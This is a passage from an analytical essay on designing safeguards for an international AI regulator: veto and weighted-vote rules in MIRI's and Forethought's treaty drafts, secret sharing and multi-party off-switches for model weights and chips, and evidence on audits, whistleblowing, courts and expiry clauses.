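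The MIRI draft's surprise inspections have a similar weakness, because either great power could prevent an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled them on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Each power would still have its own intelligence agencies, and inspectors at the other's declared data centres, but these might miss a secret data centre.

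An accused great power could also block any finding against itself, which is what Baruch wanted to prevent. The draft partly avoids this problem by letting a country with credible evidence act alone, using force as a last resort, and having the Council review the action afterwards. But if the Council needs consensus to condemn an action, the United States or China could also block criticism of its own attack. Smaller countries would have no veto, and few could carry out such an attack.

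The Council "can recall" a Director-General. The article contains no separate voting rule for this, so both members apparently have to agree. If a Director-General consistently favoured American companies and China wanted a replacement, the United States could refuse.

China could limit the damage by vetoing the Director-General's decisions one by one, having its inspectors refuse to approve training runs, or withholding its consent to the next budget. The Director-General would also need China's support for a second term, so the problem should last four years at most.

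But China can veto only decisions it knows about. If the Director-General ignored a warning, delayed an investigation or never proposed a lower threshold, there would be no decision to veto. A veto also can't recover a leaked secret. The draft is unclear about whether China could cancel an emergency change immediately, as the general veto suggests, or whether the change would stand for thirty days, as the more specific clause suggests. Thirty days is long enough for a large training run. The founders should say which rule applies.

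Letting either government dismiss the Director-General on its own would probably be worse, because the Director-General would then avoid offending either one. José Bustani lost his job at the chemical weapons organisation after one powerful member turned against him, even though the other members had to vote on his removal.

The two vetoes protect the United States and China from each other, but they don't protect anyone else if the two agree. Together the two countries could amend any article, for instance to let themselves train larger models than everyone else. Other countries can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. Adding members to the Council would help, but giving each new member a veto would make deadlock more likely.

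### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought proposes an international AGI project with weighted votes instead of equal vetoes. It calls the project "Intelsat for AGI" after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

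The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, which roughly means those that neither train very large models without permission nor attack members. The project would sell the last 23% in stages to other countries and to companies. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, and companies would have no vote.

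With its majority, the United States could settle ordinary questions alone and block anything it opposed. Forethought gives two rules for major decisions, such as releasing model weights. The main text requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, while the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. The difference may be an oversight, but the appendix's rule could put the United States in complete control.

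If countries buy the whole 23%, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points. The other eight founders have just enough to provide them if they all agree. A single country that had bought the whole 23%, perhaps China or a rich Gulf state, could also provide them. Under the appendix version, that country and the United States could make every major decision even if all the other founders objected.

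Now suppose companies buy the 23%. If only voting shares count towards the total, there are 77 points left, and the United States has

52/77 ≈ 67.5%.

That is more than two thirds, so under the appendix version the United States could choose the AI's goals, release its weights and amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. It could also remove the rule that the AI must not be loyal to a single country. The same would be true on the project's first day, before it had sold any of the 23%.

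| Who holds the 23% | US share of the votes | Extra support the US needs in the appendix version | Extra support the US needs in the main-text version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries | 52% | 14.7 points | 14.7 points, and five other founders |
| Companies, or nobody yet | 67.5% | None | Five other founders |

The United States would cross the two-thirds threshold once companies held 22 points, or only 12 if countries outside the project couldn't vote with their 10%, which is unclear. The simplest solution is to count every share in the total, including those that can't vote, so that the United States always needs another 14.7 points. Restoring the founders' condition would give stronger protection, because any four of the other eight founders could then block a major decision.

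The real Intelsat avoided the problem with a rule that required some foreign support for important decisions, however large the American share became. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, but 14 types of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

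The founders of Intelsat also agreed to renegotiate, and from 1973 a new agreement capped the American share at 40%. The United States had agreed to renegotiate because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. Forethought recognises that a government whose lead was growing might be less willing to make such a promise. If the project worked, the United States might also need its partners much less by the time they renegotiated.

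### How much power a share of the votes gives

A country's share of the votes may not reflect its influence. In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf gave the example of the governing board of Nassau County, New York, where six seats carried 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a majority was 58. Any two of the three largest seats formed a majority, so the other three could never change the result, even though one of them had 21 votes, or 18% of the total.

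The Banzhaf index measures power by counting these situations. It lists every combination of members that could pass a proposal, then counts how many of them would fail if a given member left. If member *i* is essential in ηᵢ winning combinations, its share of the power is

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ).

Under Forethought's main-text rule, if companies hold the 23%, the United States has enough votes by itself but still needs at least five of the other eight founders to agree. There are 93 such groups of founders, and the United States is essential in all of them. Each of the other eight is essential only when exactly four of the remaining seven join, which can happen in 35 ways. That makes 93 + 8 × 35 = 373 cases in which a founder is essential, so the United States has 93/373, or about 25%, of the power, and each of the others has 9.4%.

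| Rule | United States | Each other founder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | 100% | 0% |
| Major decisions, appendix version | 100% | 0% |
| Major decisions, main-text version | 25% | 9.4% |

The index treats every combination of countries as equally likely, but some governments are more likely to vote together than others. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with the United States and depend on it for much of their defence. If all four always voted with it, the United States would need only one more founder from among the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The group of five would then have 79% of the power, and each of the other four about 5%. Those four could block a decision only if they all refused to support it.

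### Six members out of nine

Six of nine founders is an example of a quorum rule, in which at least *k* of *n* parties must agree. Suppose someone wants the founders to release a dangerous model, and each has a 20% chance of giving in to bribes or threats, independently of the others. The chance that at least *k* of them give in is

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where *p* is 20% and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* members from *n*. For six of nine, the answer is about 0.3%. So a group of fairly corruptible governments can be quite hard to corrupt as a whole.

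The same rule also prevents some good decisions. If each member has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing a justified request, and four refusals are enough to block it, the request fails about 8.6% of the time.

| Members who must agree | Chance that enough are corrupt | Chance that a justified action fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 87% | Below 0.001% |
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
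| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 9 of 9 | Below 0.001% | 87% |

Requiring seven of nine votes might suit decisions to release model weights, since a release cannot be undone and can usually wait. The same rule would be bad for repairing security flaws, because a quarter of justified repairs would not get the seven votes.

The corruption figures depend heavily on governments giving in independently of one another. Suppose that 10% of the time a crisis or a powerful ally puts pressure on all nine governments, and each then has a 70% chance of giving in. The rest of the time, each has a 14.4% chance, so the average is still 20%. The chance that at least six give in rises from 0.3% to 7.3%, about 24 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the periods of pressure. If the United States and its four intelligence partners instead always acted together, with a 20% chance of giving in as a group,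 the chance would be 11.8%.

Founders should look for members that are unlikely to all face the same pressure. Nine countries that rely on one ally for defence, or on one AI model for advice, may be a weaker safeguard than five that don't. More independent members would also disagree more often, so the regulator would act more slowly.

### When one member can stop everything

Stopping a system is usually less dangerous than starting one, so founders might let any member stop one alone. Forethought wants the leaders of all founding members to have access to off-switches at the project's data centres, but does not say whether one leader could use them without the others.

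Suppose that one could, and that each of the nine governments has a 1% chance per year of doing so by mistake, because of a false alarm, a hacked system or a bad decision. The chance of at least one false stop in a year is

1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 8.6%,

or about one every 12 years. If the switch interrupted only research, that might be acceptable. If hospitals and power grids depended on the data centres, it could kill people.

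Requiring two members would reduce the chance to 0.3% a year. It would hardly weaken the protection, because even if each government had a 20% chance of failing to act in a real emergency, at least two would act more than 99.99% of the time. These figures also assume that governments make mistakes independently. A convincing fake warning could deceive several of them at once, and in a real emergency they might all trust the same mistaken reassurance.

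The rule for restarting a system matters as much as the rule for stopping it. If two of nine members could stop a system and six had to approve a restart, four could keep it off. An automatic restart after a few days would prevent this, but a dangerous system would also restart if the members were too divided to extend the stop. Members could choose a different rule for each system, depending on how many essential services relied on it.

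### Splitting the key to a model

A government that loses a vote may be able to ignore the result if the data centre is on its territory. The United States faced a similar problem with its nuclear weapons in Europe. In 1960 an American delegation found nuclear bombs loaded on German aircraft, guarded by one American soldier with a rifle. The United States later fitted such weapons with coded locks. Similar locks for AI could make a voting rule physically difficult to break.

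The best-tested method is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The organiser draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two people can combine their points to draw the line and find the 7. One point is not enough, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the secret. To require six of nine people, the organiser uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

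Model weights are far too large to divide conveniently, so engineers would encrypt them with a short key and divide the key. Forethought wants to split the encrypted weights among the founders so that six of the nine must agree before anyone can decrypt them, if technically feasible.

This lock doesn't quite match Forethought's voting rule. The United States can block the release of weights in a vote, but six of the other eight founders could decrypt them without US help if they had all the encrypted data. The founders could fix this by adding a second layer of encryption that only the United States could remove. Releasing the weights would then require the United States and the holders of six shares. The other founders would be unable to decrypt the weights if the United States refused to cooperate or lost its key.

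The mathematics behind locks that need several parties is mature, and organisations already use it. At ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, any five of seven designated people can together restore a backup of the organisation's most important security key. Practical problems can still interfere, as in February 2020, when ICANN had to postpone a ceremony for using the key because the lock on a safe had failed.

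Secret sharing protects weights in storage much better than weights in use. To run a model, the chips need the weights in readable form, so whoever controls the building may be able to copy them. Some chips encrypt data in memory to prevent this, but physical access makes attacks much easier. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from servers with this kind of protection. A government that owned the data centre could spend far more. The founders could limit how often the weights were exposed by requiring a new joint approval for each session, but anyone who copied the weights once could then run the model without approval.

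### Off-switches held by several states

A remote off-switch can work in two ways. In one, the chips run until they receive an order to stop. The host country can defeat the switch by cutting the cable that carries the order. In the other, the chips stop unless they keep receiving permission. Cutting the cable then only turns them off sooner, but a lost connection or a mistake by the people who send the permissions could also stop them.

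Scher and colleagues discuss switches that would let the United States and China each permanently disable the other's large chip clusters, and chips that would need approval from several parties to keep working. Both ideas appear in the commentary on withdrawal, but the draft does not require either. A separate article of the draft lists remote deactivation as a possible tool, but the Executive Council would operate it. If the Council needs consensus to use it, China and the United States could each block the deactivation of their own chips.

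Turning off a server remotely is easy and common. Building an off switch that a hostile government can't remove is much harder, and no two rival states are known to have such switches in each other's data centres. Scher and colleagues think current remote monitoring probably has security flaws that chip owners could exploit. Until monitoring improves, they would rely on inspectors at the site or keep the chips off. The host government could expel the inspectors, but the other countries would at least notice.

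Switches that disable chips permanently could also be dangerous in a crisis. If both sides feared losing all their chips, each might want to disable the other's first. Switches that turn chips off for a month would reduce this temptation, but would do less to deter a country that planned to leave the treaty.

Members could also put the data centres in a third country that could seize or destroy them if a member withdrew. This doesn't require new technology, but both sides would have to trust the third country. Forethought would instead put half of the project's computing power in the United States and distribute the rest among the other founders. If the United States seized its half, the others would still have theirs, but they might not have the latest model.

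### Chips whose rules change only by joint approval

An off-switch can only stop a chip, but members will often want to permit some uses and forbid others. The FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) reports by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues (2025) proposed a more flexible lock. A small extra processor next to each AI chip would check that the chip's work followed agreed rules. Both would sit inside a sealed enclosure designed to detect tampering and disable the chip if it does.

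Suppose the members want to lower the limit on training runs. Engineers write the new rule as software and publish it. Each government's own experts examine the code, and if they approve it, the government adds a digital signature that others can check but can't forge. The processor installs the update only if enough governments have signed it, for example six of nine. No Director-General could then secretly change the limit for one company, even with the help of that company's engineers.

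The same lock would slow urgent changes. If a researcher found a way to train dangerous models with much less computation, six governments would have to review and sign a new rule before the chips enforced it. Members could approve some emergency rules in advance, such as a lower limit on training computation, and let a smaller group activate them.

FlexHEG combines familiar parts, such as digital signatures and secure processors, but the complete system is much less mature than secret sharing. The reports describe a design for future chips, and engineers would still have to show that it could withstand a determined government. A state that owned thousands of the chips could break open hundreds of them to learn how the enclosure worked. The manufacturer would have an even better opportunity to tamper, because it could add a hidden weakness before sealing the chip. Members would therefore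 need to inspect random samples from the factory, and they would still have to monitor older chips in other ways.

### All-or-nothing signatures

A group that controls the permissions for chips could use them to favour its friends, for example by continuing to approve American data centres while letting those of an unpopular country shut down. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested a way to prevent this in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). Large-scale AI hardware would need signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The signatures wouldn't name any particular chip, so a set that worked for one would work for all. The chips could also require proof that the signatures were public, so that the three bodies couldn't secretly send them to a favoured customer.

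A corrupt official could then offer very little in return for a bribe, because the three bodies couldn't threaten one company or exempt another. They would probably also hesitate to stop every chip in the world over a minor dispute. But if one company trained an illegal model, they couldn't stop it alone and would have to either tolerate it or shut down everyone else's chips too. Buterin's proposal therefore suits a global emergency pause better than ordinary enforcement.

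The need for three signatures every week also creates many chances for failure. If each body had a 1% chance of missing a given week, the chance of at least one accidental worldwide shutdown in a year would be

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶ ≈ 79%,

since there are three signatures in each of 52 weeks. Requiring any two of the three would reduce this to about 1.5%, but two bodies could then keep the chips running when the third wanted a pause. A grace period of a few weeks would also prevent many accidents, although it would delay a deliberate shutdown by the same amount.

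Digital signatures are as well tested as secret sharing, but Buterin's scheme also needs chips that reliably refuse to work without them, so its maturity is closer to FlexHEG's. A country with physical possession of its chips could secretly remove the lock and keep running them during a worldwide pause, while everyone who obeyed the rules stopped. It might even cause a false emergency to gain this advantage. Inspectors would need to check the chips regularly, and other governments would need a way to restart theirs quickly if they discovered that a country had cheated.

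## Appointments, audits, whistleblowers, courts and expiry dates

A lock that needs six signatures can stop one government from changing the rules on every chip, but it can't show whether the official who recommended a medical exemption was honest. To guard against dishonest officials, the regulator would also need personnel rules, audits, staff willing to report wrongdoing and judges able to act on it. Each of these has drawbacks, and some would give an opponent a new way to attack honest officials.

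### Appointing and removing the head

Governments have often chosen senior UN officials in private. An open search makes this harder, because the criteria are public and the candidates answer questions in front of every member. The UN first held such a search for Secretary-General in 2016. But some good people won't apply if their employer will hear about it, and those who do apply may enjoy campaigning more than most.

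Vetting can uncover debts, hidden business interests and links to intelligence agencies. But a candidate's own government usually knows the most about these, and it could use the process to block its critics. From 1953 until the 1980s, the United States checked the political loyalty of Americans who worked for the UN. An AI regulator should have its own investigators and let candidates answer any accusation.

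Officials could also declare their assets when they start and every year afterwards, so that unexplained wealth would stand out. The declarations would have to cover close relatives, since the bribe in the invented exemption case went to the division head's brother. Someone would have to check the declarations against bank and company records, because officials can lie, as Vanshelboim did at UNOPS. But anyone who stole the declarations would learn which officials had large debts.

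A Director-General who wanted a second term under the MIRI draft would have a reason to please both the United States and China. A single long term removes that reason. The president of the European Central Bank, for example, serves eight years and can't serve again. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) suggests a compromise for the scientific board of a proposed UN body, whose members would serve five years and then wait two before they could return. Members might still use their first term to seek support for a second.

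But an official who can't be reappointed has less to lose. In Brazil, mayors in their second and final term are much more corrupt than mayors who can run again, according to earlier research described in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016). The comparison applies only partly, because mayors answer to voters, who lose when a mayor steals, while a Director-General would answer to governments, one of which might be asking for a corrupt favour. A single long term therefore looks better for this post than a renewable one, as long as a corrupt official can still lose a pension after leaving.

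Members also need a way to remove a bad Director-General that doesn't expose a good one to the kind of pressure that forced José Bustani out. At the European Central Bank, only the EU's Court of Justice can order the president's retirement, for serious misconduct or inability to do the job, and only if the bank's own governing bodies ask. An AI regulator could let its Council suspend the Director-General for thirty days and leave dismissal to independent judges. A government might need only those thirty days to get an exemption approved, so the acting head shouldn't be able to grant any.

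### Rules for officials in office and afterwards

Recusal means stepping aside from a case in which one has a personal interest. If the division head had declared her brother's consultancy, recusal would have taken her off the medical application. In a small field, strict recusal may leave nobody who understands the case. A company could also force a strict examiner off its case by offering her husband a job. Choosing the replacement at random would make this tactic less useful.

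Tirole recommended rotation, which breaks up long relationships between inspectors and companies but reduces expertise. Christoph proposes changing independent auditors every two years and making 30% of inspections unannounced.

Requiring two officials to sign a decision adds little if the junior one signs whatever the senior one recommends. The second official should therefore be chosen by lottery from another office and have a different boss. This slows decisions and adds one more person who could demand a bribe to approve an honest application.

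If the regulator publishes the reasons for its decisions, favouritism is easier to spot, because a rejected applicant can compare its case with a successful one. But publication can also reveal trade secrets and show applicants what to write. The regulator could publish a summary immediately, send the full file to an outside reviewer, and release the rest after several years, when most of the secrets would have lost their value.

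After officials leave, the main danger is that a company rewards an old favour with a well-paid job. Mehta proposes waiting periods before former officials can join AI companies. The ban would have to cover investment funds and consultancies too, or companies could use them to deliver the reward. The ban would also discourage engineers from joining the regulator, since two years away from industry could leave their skills out of date. Paying people while they wait would help. If 50 people left each year and each received $300,000 a year for two years, this would cost $30 million a year, which is little compared with an exemption worth $1 billion. A company could still promise an official a job in two years, but the official couldn't be sure it would keep the promise.

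### What audits did in Indonesia and Brazil

There is little direct evidence on most of these rules. Audits are the main exception. The best experiment on them, *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public grants, typically worth about $8,800. A lottery decided which villages would certainly face a government audit, and their officials learned this before construction began. The other villages had the usual chance of an audit, about 4%.

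To measure theft, engineers dug holes in the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel each contained. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the likely cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material is always lost even when nobody steals, so the team built four short test roads to find out how much.

In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. Across several calculations, the threat of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or 30%. The size of the effect is uncertain, and one estimate for the roads alone is 4.8 points, which could be due to chance.

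So almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when officials knew that auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, which rarely prove theft. Officials facing an audit also gave more jobs to relatives of the people running the project, which the auditors didn't examine. *Playing Whac-A-Mole in the Fight against Corruption* (Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier, 2021) raises a similar concern about Brazil, where officials may switch to forms of corruption that audits miss. If an AI regulator's auditors looked only at bank accounts, companies might bribe officials with jobs instead of money.

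Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. Hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending raised attendance by about 40%, but had little effect on the total amount missing. Less wage money disappeared, probably because workers notice when they aren't paid, but the invitations didn't reduce the loss of materials. The harm from a corrupt AI exemption would be spread across even more people than the cost of missing gravel, so public meetings would be a poor substitute for professional auditors.

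Since 2003, Brazil has used a national lottery to choose which municipalities to audit and which projects to examine within them. Teams of 10 to 15 well-paid auditors visit for a week or two, and the government publishes what they find. Some municipalities were drawn more than once, so Avis and colleagues could compare those being audited for the first time with those audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in those audited before. An extra audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with local media, where mayors were more likely to hear the results.

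An earlier audit also made legal action 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues used a mathematical model of mayors' choices to estimate that fear of legal and other non-electoral consequences explained 72% of the fall in corruption.

### Pay and monitoring in Buenos Aires hospitals

Higher pay is a popular remedy for corruption, and a crackdown in Buenos Aires's public hospitals in 1996–97 provides evidence on when it works. *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) tracked what the hospitals paid for basic supplies. The supplies were the same everywhere, so a hospital that paid much more than the others may have been paying for kickbacks. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months, then rose again but stayed 10% below their old level.

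While scrutiny was at its strongest, purchasing managers' pay made no difference to prices. After scrutiny eased to a moderate level, 10% more pay was associated with prices at least 2% lower. U4's *Pay for honesty?* (2008) reports that when there was hardly any scrutiny, managers at 33 hospitals earned about $375 a month more than they could have elsewhere. This had no measurable effect on prices, because the city never dismissed or even investigated any of them. In Venezuela, hospitals that paid purchasing managers more also paid more for supplies, perhaps because some directors and managers were working together.

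This fits Becker and Stigler's condition for an honest official, since a good salary deters corruption only if officials risk losing it. It also suggests that an AI regulator should spend any extra money on detecting corruption first, and raise pay once officials have some reason to fear losing their jobs.

### How far this evidence reaches

The village heads, mayors and hospital managers all had a government above them, with police and courts, but a global regulator would not. If the fear of legal and similar penalties disappeared in Brazil and nothing else changed, the 8% fall in corruption would shrink to about 2%. This calculation is crude but agrees with Lagunes (2017), who argues that monitoring works only if wrongdoers risk punishment.

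The founders could make prosecution somewhat more of a threat. The UN Convention against Corruption already requires countries to make it a crime to bribe an official of an international organisation, but they need only consider making it a crime for the official to accept. An AI treaty could require members to prosecute both sides, and state that immunity never covers bribery. Someone would also have to pass cases to prosecutors. UN Women took action against staff in five cases in 2025 and referred none to national authorities (UN Women, 2026). Perhaps none involved a serious crime, but outsiders can't easily tell.

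Auditors would also find exemptions harder to check than the gravel in a road. The closest equivalent to digging a hole in the road would be for a separate team to repeat the tests behind randomly chosen decisions, without knowing the original results. That would probably have exposed the shortened tests in the invented exemption. For a very large training run, the team should repeat the tests before training starts, because a later audit can't undo the model.

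Even if the results carried over perfectly, they would be less reassuring for AI than for roads. Cutting theft by 30% saves 30% of the money that would have been stolen. But if a single corrupt exemption could cause a catastrophe, preventing 30% of such exemptions would still leave most of the danger.

### Investigators who work for the person under investigation

Inside an international organisation, the people who look for misconduct often depend on its head. At UNOPS, for example, the ethics office receives requests for protection from retaliation, manages financial declarations and submits its annual report to the executive head (UNOPS, 2025). If the head were engaged in misconduct, the office would be reporting to the person responsible.

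Small offices are vulnerable even without interference. In the first half of 2025, UN Women's ethics function consisted of an adviser and a junior analyst on a temporary contract (UN Women, 2026). The adviser left on 1 July, while management was still reviewing how to organise the function. There may have been no ill intent, but a head who wanted to avoid scrutiny could weaken an ethics office in the same way, by reviewing its structure and leaving a post empty.

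The UN's main internal watchdog, the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), has more protection. The Secretary-General needs the General Assembly's approval to appoint or dismiss its director, who serves one five-year term. But OIOS is still part of the organisation it investigates. The Joint Inspection Unit is further removed, since the General Assembly elects its inspectors and they work independently (Raja, 2018, *Improvements needed to whistleblower policies in UN system*). Lieberman (2018) calls it the UN's only external oversight body that can investigate.

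An AI regulator could combine these arrangements. Member states would elect a chief investigator for a single term, with a budget fixed several years ahead, and the investigator would send findings to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. But governments would compete to control this post too. A hostile investigator could open one case after another against a Director-General who had offended a large member, and even baseless cases would take up time and damage reputations.

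### Retaliation against UN whistleblowers

Investigators often need help from staff who saw what happened. In the invented exemption, the testers knew the original scores, but their boss could decide whether to renew their contracts. If an AI company had benefited, testers who spoke up might also struggle to find work in the industry.

James Wasserstrom, an American who worked for the UN mission in Kosovo, reported suspected corruption around a planned power station in 2007. UN police detained him and searched his home. The UN's Ethics Office concluded that this wasn't retaliation. The UN Dispute Tribunal ruled in his favour in 2012, but the Appeals Tribunal overturned the ruling in 2014, holding that staff couldn't challenge the Ethics Office's conclusion in court.

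The broader evidence comes mainly from the Joint Inspection Unit, whose *Review of Whistle-blower Policies and Practices in United Nations System Organizations* (Cronin and Afifi, 2018) covered 28 organisations. Lieberman reports that Cronin and Afifi found the protection policies inconsistent and of limited effect in practice. According to Transparency International, fewer than half of the staff surveyed for the review thought their organisation had a culture favourable to whistleblowers.

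The UN has since treated the problem as a priority, and OIOS (2026) lists stronger protection against retaliation among its key risk areas. Staff who suffer retaliation can ask the Ethics Office for help. As UN Today explains, the office first checks whether they did something the rules protect, such as reporting fraud, and whether this seems to have contributed to their treatment. If so, it passes the case on.

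Requests to the United Nations Ethics Office about protection against retaliation rose from 128 in 2021 to 278 in 2025. These include requests for advice and don't show how often retaliation happened. Staff might be suffering more of it, or they might trust the office more. Low figures are just as hard to interpret. The UN's population agency, UNFPA, received 11 formal requests for protection in 2025 (UNFPA, 2026), but some staff may have been too frightened to ask.

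Governments can press an organisation to protect whistleblowers by withholding money. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Enforce the Law to Improve U.N. Whistle-blower Protections* (2017) describes an American law that withholds 15% of US contributions from organisations that don't follow best practice on whistleblower protection. By April 2017 the United States had used this power only once. Cutting funds would put pressure on a Director-General, but it would also give the largest contributor another way to threaten a Director-General who is honest.

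*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) has a more detailed plan, written for a US government project. Technical staff could raise a safety concern anonymously through a representative, who would argue the case for them. Under a procedure borrowed from American nuclear regulators, three experts from outside the staff's chain of command would have to decide the matter, and staff could appeal. This is better than a hotline whose reports a manager can ignore. But if only three employees had seen a test result, their boss could guess who had complained. An international version should also let staff take the complaint to the outside investigator, and compensate them if they lose their careers. Large payments might tempt some people to exaggerate.

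### Courts and review panels

People outside an international organisation usually have even less protection than its staff. In 2010, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and roughly 10,000 people died. The UN refused to consider victims' claims for compensation. Victims sued in New York, but in 2016 an American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity. Immunity does protect international organisations from governments that could otherwise use their own courts to punish or control them.

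*Jam v. IFC* showed that immunity has limits. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank Group, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. Local fishers and farmers sued it in the United States, arguing that the plant had polluted their air, land and water and that the IFC had failed to supervise it. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that under American law, international organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities. The fishers and farmers still lost, because lower courts decided that their case was mainly about conduct in India and that the exception for commercial activities in the United States therefore didn't apply.

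The ruling would probably do little to help a company challenge an AI regulator, because granting or refusing a licence is a government function, not a commercial one. A regulator that sold access to its own models might be easier to sue, but its founding treaty could give it complete immunity, as the UN's rules do for the UN.

Staff can go to special tribunals, such as the one that ruled for Bustani, but these are for employment disputes. Some organisations have panels for outsiders, such as the World Bank's Inspection Panel, which investigates complaints from people who say a project has harmed them. Its three members serve one five-year term and can never work for the Bank afterwards, which removes the hope of a later job. But they report to the Bank's board and can't order the Bank to pay compensation.

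A UN procedure for people under terrorism sanctions goes further. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU measures that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he hadn't had a fair chance to answer the accusations. The UN then created an ombudsperson to review such cases. If the ombudsperson recommends taking someone off the list of suspected ISIS and al-Qaeda supporters, that person is removed by default after 60 days, unless the whole sanctions committee agrees to keep them on it or a member refers the case to the Security Council.

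An AI regulator could use the same default for exemptions or certificates that officials had refused unfairly. But inaction should not restart a training run that officials had paused for fear that the model was dangerous. The pause could instead stay in force while the case went to judges, who would hear it within days. Kadi's case also suggests that national courts could refuse to enforce an unfair order, which would protect companies but might end a worldwide halt in some countries.

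Christoph proposes a tribunal of nine judges with staggered six-year terms, and hearings within 48 hours for immediate safety risks. Mehta wants companies to be able to challenge in court a decision that subjects them to stricter rules. His plan can rely on existing American courts, but a global tribunal would depend on member states to appoint its judges. From 2017 the United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. An AI treaty should let judges stay until their successors take office, though a government that liked the current judges could then block their replacements.

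### Boards that approve risky decisions

Courts usually review a decision after it has harmed someone. Hastings-Woodhouse would require approval from a board of technical experts before the most dangerous steps, including each training run at a new scale and the first internal use of a new model. The board would need a supermajority for decisions that are hard to reverse, and Congress would make the board's decisions binding. By contrast, the US Energy Department must respond to recommendations from the board that oversees safety at its nuclear weapons sites, but can reject them.

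Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board's power by confining it to technical safety and leaving strategy to others. The plan doesn't cover the wider danger of concentrated power. A board like this might approve a model that was reliable, secure and secretly loyal to one government. An international version would have to check models for loyalty too, and its members would need to come from several countries that couldn't dismiss them.

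Risk monitors would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage, while other people decided whether to continue. If the same officials did both, they might lower a 5% estimate to 1% because they had already decided to go ahead. There is no established method for making such estimates, so the monitors could be badly wrong. Their estimates would still make it harder for a leader to claim later that nobody had warned of the danger.

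Mehta suggests an oversight board that has seats for AI companies and civil society and publishes reports on how the regulator used companies' data. Such a board could reveal spying that a purely technical board might miss. But the companies would be overseeing their own regulator, so they should have no vote on cases that affect them or their competitors.

### Expiry dates

Members could also give the regulator's powers a time limit. Mehta proposes sunset clauses so that a government that inherits the system can't keep using it without asking the legislature again. A corrupt regulator would then have to persuade its members to renew its powers. Without such a clause, the members would have to agree to abolish the regulator, which is much harder if one of them benefits.

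An expiry date could end a needed restraint at a bad moment. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Its text allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries had already used. If a halt on superintelligence expired during a dispute, both sides might resume training out of fear that the other already had. Under the MIRI draft's rule that the United States and China must agree, either could end the halt by refusing to renew it.

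Frequent renewals add up to a large risk. Suppose that a halt needs to last 30 years, members must renew it every five, and each renewal has a 10% chance of failing because of some unrelated quarrel. The halt would need five renewals, and the chance that at least one failed would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a safer design. After 25 years, its members had to choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods, so ending it immediately wasn't an option. In 1995 they made it permanent. Countries without nuclear weapons won some promises in return but lost the bargaining power that a future renewal would have given them.

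An AI treaty could let the officials' discretion expire while the limits on training stayed in force. If members failed to agree to renew that discretion, nobody could grant new exemptions or raise a threshold, but inspections would continue. Members could vote on renewal 18 months before the deadline, and a simple majority could grant one short extension. Keeping the limits in force by default would protect the halt, but it would also help a country that wanted the halt to last forever, for instance because it had the best models when training stopped. A wider review every ten years, with a public report from outside experts, would at least make that country defend its position.

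Forethought treats its whole treaty as an interim arrangement. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee could decide when AGI had arrived, so whoever influenced the committee could bring the deadline forward or delay it. Five years might also be far too long if superintelligence followed AGI within months. The draft doesn't explain what would happen if members missed the deadline. The current rules might continue, which would suit whichever country they favoured. The founders should decide what happens in that case while nobody knows who will benefit.

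### Matching the safeguards to the abuses

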